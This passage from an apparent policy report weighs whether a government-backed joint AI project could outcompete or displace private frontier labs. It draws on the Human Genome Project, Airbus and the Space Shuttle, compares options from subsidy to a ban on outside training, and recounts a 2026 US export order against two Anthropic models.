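| Gives rivals useful knowledge | Higher | More | Higher |
| Speeds up the race | Higher | More, if suppliers can deliver | Higher |
| Deters investors | Lower | Fewer | Could rise or fall |

Timing would help separate effects that look alike. Labs that felt threatened could order more chips as soon as governments approved the project's budget, but they could use its discoveries only after it had made some. Shorter safety tests before each release would also suggest that labs were racing. Displacement would mean that labs stopped expanding their training runs even when they could get and afford the chips. A lab that trained smaller models only because it couldn't get chips would probably expand its training runs again when supply recovered.

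Economists would still have to work out what would have happened without the project. Governments are most likely to fund a joint project during an AI boom, when private labs are growing regardless, and there are too few labs for a study like the one on defence spending. A parliament unexpectedly approving or cancelling the budget would give them a better test. Anthropic is now on the stock market, so its share price could react within minutes. A fall after an approval would suggest that investors took the project seriously, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic was about to stop frontier training, because more expensive staff and chips would also hurt its profits. Its next few financial reports would be more useful, since they would show whether it was still signing contracts for more compute.

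## Have public projects beaten private rivals before?

Publicly backed projects have caught up with private companies before, and some of those companies then left the market. The Human Genome Project tied with a private rival and undermined its business. Airbus took about three decades to catch up with Boeing. The US Space Shuttle had almost replaced privately built rockets when an accident forced the government to bring them back.

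Supporters of a joint AI project often cite such precedents. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes an international lab modelled on the aircraft maker. Abecassis and colleagues list Airbus and the Human Genome Project among their examples, though they accept that an AI partnership would have to move much faster. Three chosen cases can't give a success rate, and are more useful for working out what each project needed to compete. People remember these three partly because they were so large, and a different selection might include Concorde and Quaero. Britain and France paid for Concorde, a supersonic airliner, but airlines received only 14. Quaero was a Franco-German search engine announced in 2005 as a rival to Google, and Germany left the project the next year.

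### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA within 15 years, for about $3 billion. The US government provided most of the money. By May 1998 the project had finished only a few per cent of the sequence. That month the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that planned to read the whole sequence in three years for perhaps $300 million.

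The public side had less than ten times as much as its private rival to spend on the race, because the public budget also covered maps, new techniques and the genomes of other organisms. The public side later estimated that its rough draft of the human genome cost about $300 million.

Competition made the public project faster. Its leaders moved up the completion date from 2005 to 2003 and concentrated the work in a few large laboratories. Donald Kennedy, then editor of *Science*, said the world got the genome sooner because Venter entered the race, according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* describes how the White House pressed the two sides to settle their differences. Both sides announced working drafts together on 26 June 2000 and published them in February 2001. The public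 project finished its sequence in April 2003.

Celera had a large advantage because it could use everything its rival produced. The public laboratories put new data on the internet every day, while Celera withheld its own. Celera had planned to read the genome ten times over, because repeated readings help a computer fit the fragments together. It read the genome about five times and added public data equivalent to roughly three more readings. Public money also reached Celera's parent company, which sold sequencing machines to both sides.

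Free public data hurt Celera's business much more than its science. The company planned to sell subscriptions to its database, but its data on any gene was exclusive only until the public project sequenced the same gene. Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data* reports that about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions subscribed at the peak. Subscriptions brought in hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Scientist's *Dueling Databases*, but Celera was still losing money. A press report in GRAIN's *Celera to quit selling genome information* blames the public project, which offered scientists much the same information free.

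By early 2002 Celera was turning to drug development and Venter had left. In 2005 the company stopped selling subscriptions and gave its data to GenBank, the public archive. Celera gave up the business it was founded for even though the state had reserved nothing for the public project.

A public lab that released a frontier model free might do similar harm to OpenAI's subscriptions. But in early March 2000, when anyone could already download the public data for free, Celera still raised more than $900 million by selling new shares. Its share price fell sharply two weeks later, after President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair urged scientists everywhere to release raw genome data.

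### Airbus and the American aircraft makers

In the 1960s Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed dominated the market for large airliners, and European manufacturers had lost too much money on earlier aircraft to try again alone. In 1967 the French, German and British governments agreed to pay the full development cost of a new airliner, the A300, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. The Airbus consortium was formed in 1970.

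Most of the support came as launch aid, government loans that Airbus repaid with a royalty on each aircraft it sold. If an aircraft sold badly, the governments lost their money. USTR's *WTO Appellate Body Confirms Landmark Decision Against $18 Billion in European Subsidies* (2011), a summary by the US trade office that brought the case, counts about $15 billion of launch aid over 40 years and $3 billion of other support. American Compass (2023), a think tank that favours industrial policy, puts launch aid alone at more than $22 billion by 2018. According to FlightGlobal, the European side replied that Airbus had repaid over €7 billion since 1992, 40% more than it received in that period, and that Boeing had also received large subsidies.

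Even the government loans that Airbus repaid could have been decisive, because private lenders would not have taken the same risk. A World Trade Organization panel concluded that without launch aid, Airbus could not have launched any of its existing aircraft "as and when it did" (quoted in Leeham News, 2010).

#### Why it took decades

Airbus delivered only 57 aircraft in its first five years of production, from 1974 to 1978. It first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after the consortium formed.

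Experience gave Boeing much of its advantage. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, describe this with a learning curve:

cost of the next aircraft = h × K^(−0.2).

K is the number of aircraft the company has already built, and h sets the cost of the first one. Each doubling of K cuts the cost of the next aircraft by about 13%.

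By 1987, Boeing had built 1,070 narrow-bodied aircraft of the relevant types and Airbus had built none (Klepper 1994, *Industrial Policy in the Transport Aircraft Industry*). If both companies had started with the same initial costs and each then built 1,000 more, Airbus's next aircraft would cost about 16% more than Boeing's. After 3,000 more each, the difference would be about 6%. European governments therefore had to accept losses for a long time, but Airbus's cost disadvantage shrank as it built more aircraft.

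#### Who left the market?

Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s. Boeing, the strongest of the three American manufacturers, stayed in the market and bought McDonnell Douglas, including its factories, in 1997. Airbus was only partly responsible for the two exits. Baldwin and Krugman point out that Lockheed's L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 were very similar wide-bodied aircraft in a market too small for both, and that both companies lost heavily. Airbus's later models probably did more to weaken McDonnell Douglas in the 1990s.

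#### Was the subsidy worth it?

Economists disagree about whether Europe gained, largely because they make different assumptions about what would have happened without Airbus.

Baldwin and Krugman simulated competition between Airbus's A300 and Boeing's 767. In the version they find more realistic, Boeing would have charged about a third more if Airbus had not existed. The subsidy cost Europe about $1.5 billion in 1974 dollars, and European buyers gained almost as much from lower prices, leaving a net loss of $37 million when future gains and costs are discounted at 5% a year. At 3%, Europe gained about half a billion dollars, and at 10% it lost almost $900 million.

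Klepper modelled the whole family of Airbus aircraft up to 2006. In the model, Europe was $7.7 billion better off (in 1986 dollars) with Airbus than with a Boeing monopoly. But if governments paid $20 billion in subsidies, as some projections suggested, European taxpayers and customers would together be about $10 billion worse off, while Airbus gained. Europe was $3.7 billion worse off with Airbus than with two established American manufacturers, even before considering who paid the subsidies. Europe's gain therefore depends on whether Lockheed or McDonnell Douglas would have remained a serious competitor to Boeing.

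Irwin and Pavcnik, in *Airbus versus Boeing revisited*, used actual prices from 1969 to 1998. They found that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after a 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe limited subsidies, including by capping direct support at 33% of development costs. Without better information on production costs, they could not say whether the original subsidies for Airbus's entry into the market had paid off. These studies also did not count the value of independence from American suppliers, a main reason middle powers might want their own AI lab.

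### The Space Shuttle and private rockets

The Shuttle came closer to eliminating its competitors than Airbus did, and it had much more help from the state. Private companies built the older American rockets, Delta, Atlas and Titan, but federal agencies bought them and arranged the launches. NASA wanted the reusable Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, to take over nearly all of that work. Developing it cost $22 billion including interest, according to Resources' *Space Transportation Policy*.

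Most of the Shuttle's costs were the same however often it flew, so it had to carry a lot of cargo to become cheap. NASA used low prices to attract commercial satellites. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a satellite that would have cost $15 million to launch on the Shuttle, $25 million on a Delta and $30 million on Europe's Ariane rocket. The Congressional Budget Office's *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* (1986) explains that NASA set prices to cover the estimated extra cost of each commercial flight. The real costs kept exceeding the estimates, so taxpayers were in effect subsidising the customers.

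The government also reserved much of its own cargo for the Shuttle. Congress made it the primary launch system for military and civilian government missions, in a law that appears in NASA's *42 USC Sec. 2466 Shuttle pricing policy*. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the Air Force was to use eight Shuttle flights a year, but it could also buy ten ordinary rockets (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Federal agencies accounted for about 70% of the spacecraft the United States launched between 1970 and 1985, so whichever launcher they chose had most of the market.

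#### How the other rockets nearly disappeared

As satellites moved to the Shuttle, the cost of the older rockets' factories and launch pads was spread over fewer launches. The price of a Delta launch rose from $5 million in 1970 to $26 million in 1980, according to the MIT notes, and general inflation explains only part of the increase. The higher price gave customers another reason to choose the Shuttle.

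By January 1986 the United States was preparing to close the Delta and Atlas rocket production lines. That year the Heritage Foundation's essay *What Next for NASA* accused NASA of hindering companies that wanted to sell launches themselves.

The Shuttle never flew often enough to justify the plan. In 1979 NASA forecast demand for the equivalent of 44 full Shuttle flights in 1985, but all launches that year, including those on ordinary rockets, came to about 12.

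NASA had no control over Ariane, the Shuttle's main commercial rival. The French space agency owned a third of the company that sold Ariane launches, and European governments paid for the rocket's development. According to the Congressional Budget Office, Europe built Ariane partly because the United States hesitated in 1971 to launch a European communications satellite that would have competed with Intelsat.

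#### What changed after Challenger

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and NASA did not fly another Shuttle until September 1988. New rockets took two to three years to build, so the United States could launch very little in the meantime. Congress raised an order for large Titan rockets from 10 to 23 and approved a new medium-sized rocket.

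In August President Reagan took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle. The Los Angeles Times article *Reagan Orders Shuttle, Limits NASA Mission* reported that companies expected to start launching within two and a half to three years, using rockets developed for the Air Force. McDonnell Douglas made the first licensed commercial launch to orbit in August 1989. According to the space historian Logsdon, the Shuttle went on to carry almost only NASA's own payloads.

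Private launch companies therefore got their chance because government policy changed, not because their rockets were cheaper or better. If a joint AI project displaced private labs and then failed, governments might also have to wait years for a replacement.

### What did the public projects have in common?

| | Human Genome Project | Airbus | Space Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was ahead at the start? | The public project, though it had sequenced little when Celera appeared | American companies | Existing rockets, which private companies built |
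| What did public money buy? | Genome data, free to everyone | New aircraft, through loans repaid from sales | A reusable spacecraft and cheap launches |
| What did the state reserve for its side? | Nothing | No protected market, though state-owned Air France was the first customer | Most government cargo |
| How long did it take? | Two years to a joint draft, five to a finished sequence | 33 years to pass Boeing's deliveries | About five years from first flight to near-monopoly in the United States |
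| Did the private side leave? | Celera stopped selling genome data | Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas did, but Boeing stayed | Rocket makers prepared to close production lines, then recovered |

All three projects could spend about as much as any private rival. The two genome drafts cost similar amounts, and Baldwin and Krugman assume that the A300 and the 767 each cost $1.5 billion to develop. No private company spent close to $22 billion on a competitor to the Shuttle. A joint AI project would start from a much weaker position, because hyperscalers' annual spending is far above any budget that governments have offered. Leicht's $500 billion plan would come closest to matching private spending, at least that of a single lab.

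The state's purchasing power would also help a public AI project less than it helped the Shuttle. The Shuttle could take most of the American launch market because federal agencies were most of that market. AI labs have many more customers. Anthropic's revenue kept growing even as the Pentagon dropped its models from most classified work.

### How does AI differ?

AI models go out of date much faster than aircraft. Baldwin and Krugman estimate that a successful aircraft design lasts about 20 years, so Airbus could enter late and still sell the same model for a long time. The human genome sequence barely changes, so once the public project had finished it, Celera had no newer version to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic replace their best models within months. A public lab that matched one of those models and released its own for free would have to do so again each time a new one came out, while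 the private labs could keep charging for their newer models.

Leading labs also use their models to help build the next ones. Boeing's costs fell as it built more aircraft, but each additional aircraft lowered them by less, which let Airbus narrow the gap. With AI, the gap could widen instead. Suppose a lab's unreleased models let it make 18 months of progress in a year, while a joint project using public models makes 12. The project would fall another six months behind every year. Abecassis and colleagues expect AI that can match top researchers to widen the gap in a similar way, and see this as a reason to start soon.

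Like genome data, and unlike aircraft, an AI model costs almost nothing to copy. The public genome project released its data daily, and Celera, its private rival, used that data to keep up. A public AI project would probably borrow from private labs at first, but those labs have no policy of daily release and can stop publishing whatever helps the project most.

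## Would the project have to restrict its rivals, and which states could do that?

A joint project meant to end private frontier training would probably have to restrict private labs, and only the United States could restrict most of the leading ones. Subsidies and government customers could help the project compete, but the richest labs have enough money and customers of their own to keep training frontier models.

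### From subsidy to prohibition

Governments could favour the project in six ways, which the table lists from open competition to prohibition.

| Step | What governments do | What happens to private labs |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Pay for the project's chips, staff and power | They face a richer competitor |
| Guaranteed purchases | Promise to buy the project's models for public services | They lose some government customers |
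| First place in the queue | Make suppliers fill the project's orders first | They wait longer and pay more |
| Reserved inputs | Keep certain chips, sites or data for the project alone | They can't buy those inputs at any price |
| Limits on rivals' sales | Stop labs from selling some models, or from selling to some customers | They earn less to spend on the next model |
| Ban on outside training | Forbid others to do training runs above a set size | They must stop or break the law |

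Under the first two steps, labs can still buy whatever they can afford. A project that beat them this way would win on performance, though with taxpayers' money. EU state aid rules could delay a subsidy, because member governments usually need the Commission's approval before subsidising a company that competes with others.

The third step starts to take inputs away from rivals, because during a shortage, chips that go to the project first reach other buyers later. How much this contributes to the project's lead depends on the size of its order. In the earlier example, 30% of the AI chips made in 2026 would give the project about 4.6 times OpenAI's research compute. The ratio would still be 3.6 if OpenAI had lost no chips, so most of the lead would come from the project's own machines. With 60% of the chips, the ratio would be 13, compared with about 7 if OpenAI had lost none, so nearly half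 of the advantage would come from OpenAI's loss of chips.

A very large priority order is therefore hard to distinguish from a reservation. From the fourth step on, the project could beat its rivals even with worse methods and management, because they could not get what they needed to compete.

### Is exclusive access a ban in all but name?

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance, since private companies would already have claimed the current one. If the pilot went well, suppliers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private labs could join the partnership, train smaller models, build on the partnership's models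 or buy its old chips when it upgraded.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, uses the term "de-facto ban" for much the same policy. She suggests that the US government might use the Defense Production Act to monopolise the necessary computing power, with results similar to nationalising the labs. She adds that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

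At first, exclusive access would be much milder than a ban, because companies could still use the chips they already have for training runs that a ban would forbid. About 290,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could reach Forethought's proposed limit of 10^27 operations in 100 days. If OpenAI has 7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, it could use half of them for a run 12 times the limit without buying another chip.

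The difference would shrink over several years, as the lab's chips aged and the project bought better ones. A lab that could never replace its chips would eventually be unable to train frontier models, even if doing so remained legal.

Reserving only the newest generation of chips would do much less. A dollar buys about 30% more compute each year, so a lab limited to last year's chips would pay roughly 30% more for the same compute. That assumes the lab could buy enough of them, which might be hard if factories switched production to the new chips.

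Reserving all advanced chips for the project would create a different problem, because no proposed project could spend nearly as much on them as the large technology companies do. Governments would have to either leave factories idle or let private companies buy chips on condition that they didn't use them for frontier training, which would be a ban in the ordinary sense.

### What do the proposals choose?

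*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most restrictive plan. Its consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member governments would order cloud companies to block any other training run above 10^24 operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI had used about 20 times that amount to train GPT-4, which was already on sale. Members would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside the consortium. The consortium would lower the training limit as better methods got more capability from the same compute.

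Hausenloy and colleagues would use a moratorium to rule out open competition, which their project would probably lose. The project would develop new kinds of AI that are easier to understand and control, but the examples they give "cannot compete with black box systems" that receive more compute. They also expect a competitive market to favour unsafe systems.

Forethought wants both a ban on outside frontier training and much larger training runs inside the project. The ban seems to reflect doubt that a lead would provide enough safety, rather than doubt that the project could take the lead. Even a project with a long lead can't stop a lab that trails by a year from building something dangerous.

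The plan also includes measures between subsidy and prohibition. Forethought suggests that other members could persuade the United States to join by helping to put it first in line for leading chips, and might even guarantee that suppliers would sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the project.

The Oxford blueprint and Leicht's plan leave private labs free to train. This is weak evidence of confidence that a joint project could outcompete the labs, because a coalition of middle powers has no authority to stop OpenAI from training models in California. Neither plan requires the labs to stop. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that access to computing power currently means access to American chips, and they assume that this access will continue.

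Leicht's plan includes protectionist measures that would limit American labs' sales in the coalition, so competition wouldn't be completely open. He offers the plan partly to show what AI sovereignty would cost, and thinks that in the real world "none of this will happen."

So none of these plans, including Belfield's, relies on open competition to drive private labs out of frontier training. Some would remove them through chip allocation or the law, and the others would let them stay.

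### The case for leaving development to companies

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) argues for keeping AI development in companies. In its model, people and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more companies building AGI. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom describes this as close to the existing arrangement. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 has since brought the existing arrangement closer to the model.

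Part of his case is that international organisations are often slow, and he doubts they could run a globally competitive AGI project. When he wrote, none was running a frontier project, and no national government was publicly known to be running one. Countries could take years to negotiate a treaty, and the resulting institution would be largely untested. Company law and property rights already exist, and powerful people in many countries have an interest in defending them. Foreign governments that owned shares might also feel less need to race, because they would profit if the company succeeded.

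Bostrom also disputes the idea that public ownership is necessarily fairer. A nationalised American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. Even if every American had an equal stake, he estimates that ownership would have a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, of about 0.96. He puts the coefficient for global share ownership slightly lower, at around 0.90–0.92.

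This argument is weaker against a joint project. The nine founding members in Forethought's plan have about 9% of the world's population, roughly twice the American share. The plan would also reserve 10% of the project's equity for all countries that agreed not to train frontier models without permission, so a poor country could benefit without having money to invest. Under Bostrom's model, it would mostly depend on taxes, charity or somebody buying shares on its behalf.

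Shares also give foreign investors limited protection from the host government. Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict sales of advanced AI to other countries, and that rivals might therefore keep building their own. A French pension fund could own part of Anthropic even if nobody in France could use the company's best model.

One version of his model would restrict competition too. If governments wanted a single company to lead, they could subsidise it, limit its competitors' access to advanced chips and suspend antitrust law so that it could buy those competitors. Even a company with private investors and commercial discipline might therefore need state help to become the only frontier developer.

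### How quickly can a government restrict a private model?

In June 2026 the US government took a leading AI model out of service in a single evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for everyone late that night. Anthropic says Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people.

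A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the export controls on the company's response to the government's concerns.

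The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the models (Axios 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*). The government had already let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return for the full release, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). It also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

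Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model. The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used a procedure for confidentially telling a single company that it needs a licence. The essay casts doubt on whether letting a foreigner send questions to a model counts as exporting it, because the user never receives the model's weights. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, when the models had been offline for 11 days.

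The executive branch of one country could therefore act within hours, without passing a new law, getting a court's approval or consulting its allies. Other governments can restrict models too, but mostly within their own markets. The EU, for example, could keep Fable 5 out of Europe but could not make Anthropic withdraw it in America.

The order restricted who could use the models but did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones. If all the company's sales had stopped for 18 days, it would have lost only about $2.3 billion in revenue at its second-quarter rate, and its other models remained available throughout. Its revenue kept growing the following quarter. A restriction lasting years would be far more damaging, particularly if it kept foreign researchers from working on a lab's best models. But a government that wanted to stop frontier training would need a different power, and in the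 United States a lasting ban would probably require an act of Congress.

### Which coalition could make the labs stop?

The table compares three possible coalitions. Privileged access here includes reserved inputs and, where the members have the authority, legal limits on rivals.

| Coalition | Inputs it controls | What it could withhold | Displacement without privileged access | Displacement with privileged access |
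|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and allies | Chip design, EUV machines, most advanced memory, most frontier labs | Chips, federal sites, export licences, permission to train | Unlikely | Plausible for American labs, much less so for Chinese ones |
| EU, Canada and Australia | EUV machines, some raw materials, power, their own markets | EUV machines, materials, local sites, market access | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
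| United States, China and others | Chip design, many raw materials, nearly all frontier labs | Almost everything a frontier lab needs | Unlikely | Most plausible, but the coalition is hard to form |

#### A coalition led by the United States

Abecassis and colleagues put the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, but without privileged access to that power, a US-led project would have to bid against the companies that own most of it. The project might match one lab or even lead for a while, but the labs would still have customers and investors.

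Being first in the queue for new chips could give the project a substantial lead. It probably wouldn't displace the labs, since even an order for 30% of a year's chips would delay OpenAI by only about two months. To displace them, the government would need to cut them off from most new chips for several years or ban outside training. It could make this easier to accept by hiring the labs as contractors, as Forethought proposes.

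American politics might prevent either step. Belfield noted in 2024 that technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value, and that much of that value depended on their prospects in AI. A president who shut them out of the frontier could cause a stock market crash. He therefore thinks the companies would have to be willing partners who could profit from the project.

China's labs, which are only months behind, would remain outside the restrictions. If the project stopped its American rivals and then paused for six months, a Chinese lab could overtake it unless the project had first built a longer lead. Tighter export controls would slow the Chinese labs, but those labs also use Chinese chips.

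Allies would have reason to worry that the United States could take over the project. Forethought would give the United States 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Every founding member would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The Fable 5 order suggests why allies might insist on safeguards like these.

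#### Middle powers without the United States

A coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia could reserve power, sites and public data for its project, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still have their own in the United States. The coalition could also close its markets to both labs, but these markets make up only about a fifth of the world economy. In the earlier investment example, investors would keep funding a lab even if success were worth a fifth less.

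Threatening to withhold EUV machines might keep the project supplied with chips, as Leicht hopes, but carrying out the threat would hurt the project too. With that much privileged access to chips, the coalition might keep competing, but it couldn't force its rivals out.

More members would help the project restrict its rivals. South Korea would add control over memory chips, and Britain has some authority over London-based Google DeepMind, though Alphabet could move the work to California. Belfield thinks a project with the Netherlands, East Asia, Britain and Canada could compete with an American one, and would slow the American project by withholding resources. But he calls this very much a second-best option, because its East Asian members depend on the United States for defence. He thinks such a project is more useful as a threat to persuade Washington to include its allies.

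#### The United States and China together

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion the proposed consortium. According to the Oxford blueprint, the two countries have about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and almost every frontier lab is subject to one government or the other. A shared project would still face rich labs in both countries unless the governments restricted them. The two governments could stop most frontier training at home and use their hold over chips and materials to discourage it elsewhere.

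Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable, because of the risk of espionage and theft. Forethought would invite China to join later but assumes the United States would reject China as a founder. Each government would also worry that the other was training a secret model. Hausenloy and colleagues would have members verify one another's enforcement, but they don't address whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

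If the two governments trusted each other enough to enforce a ban, they could stop the private labs without building anything together. They might still want a joint project to develop AI safely or share its benefits, but the ban would have stopped the labs regardless of how good the project's models were.
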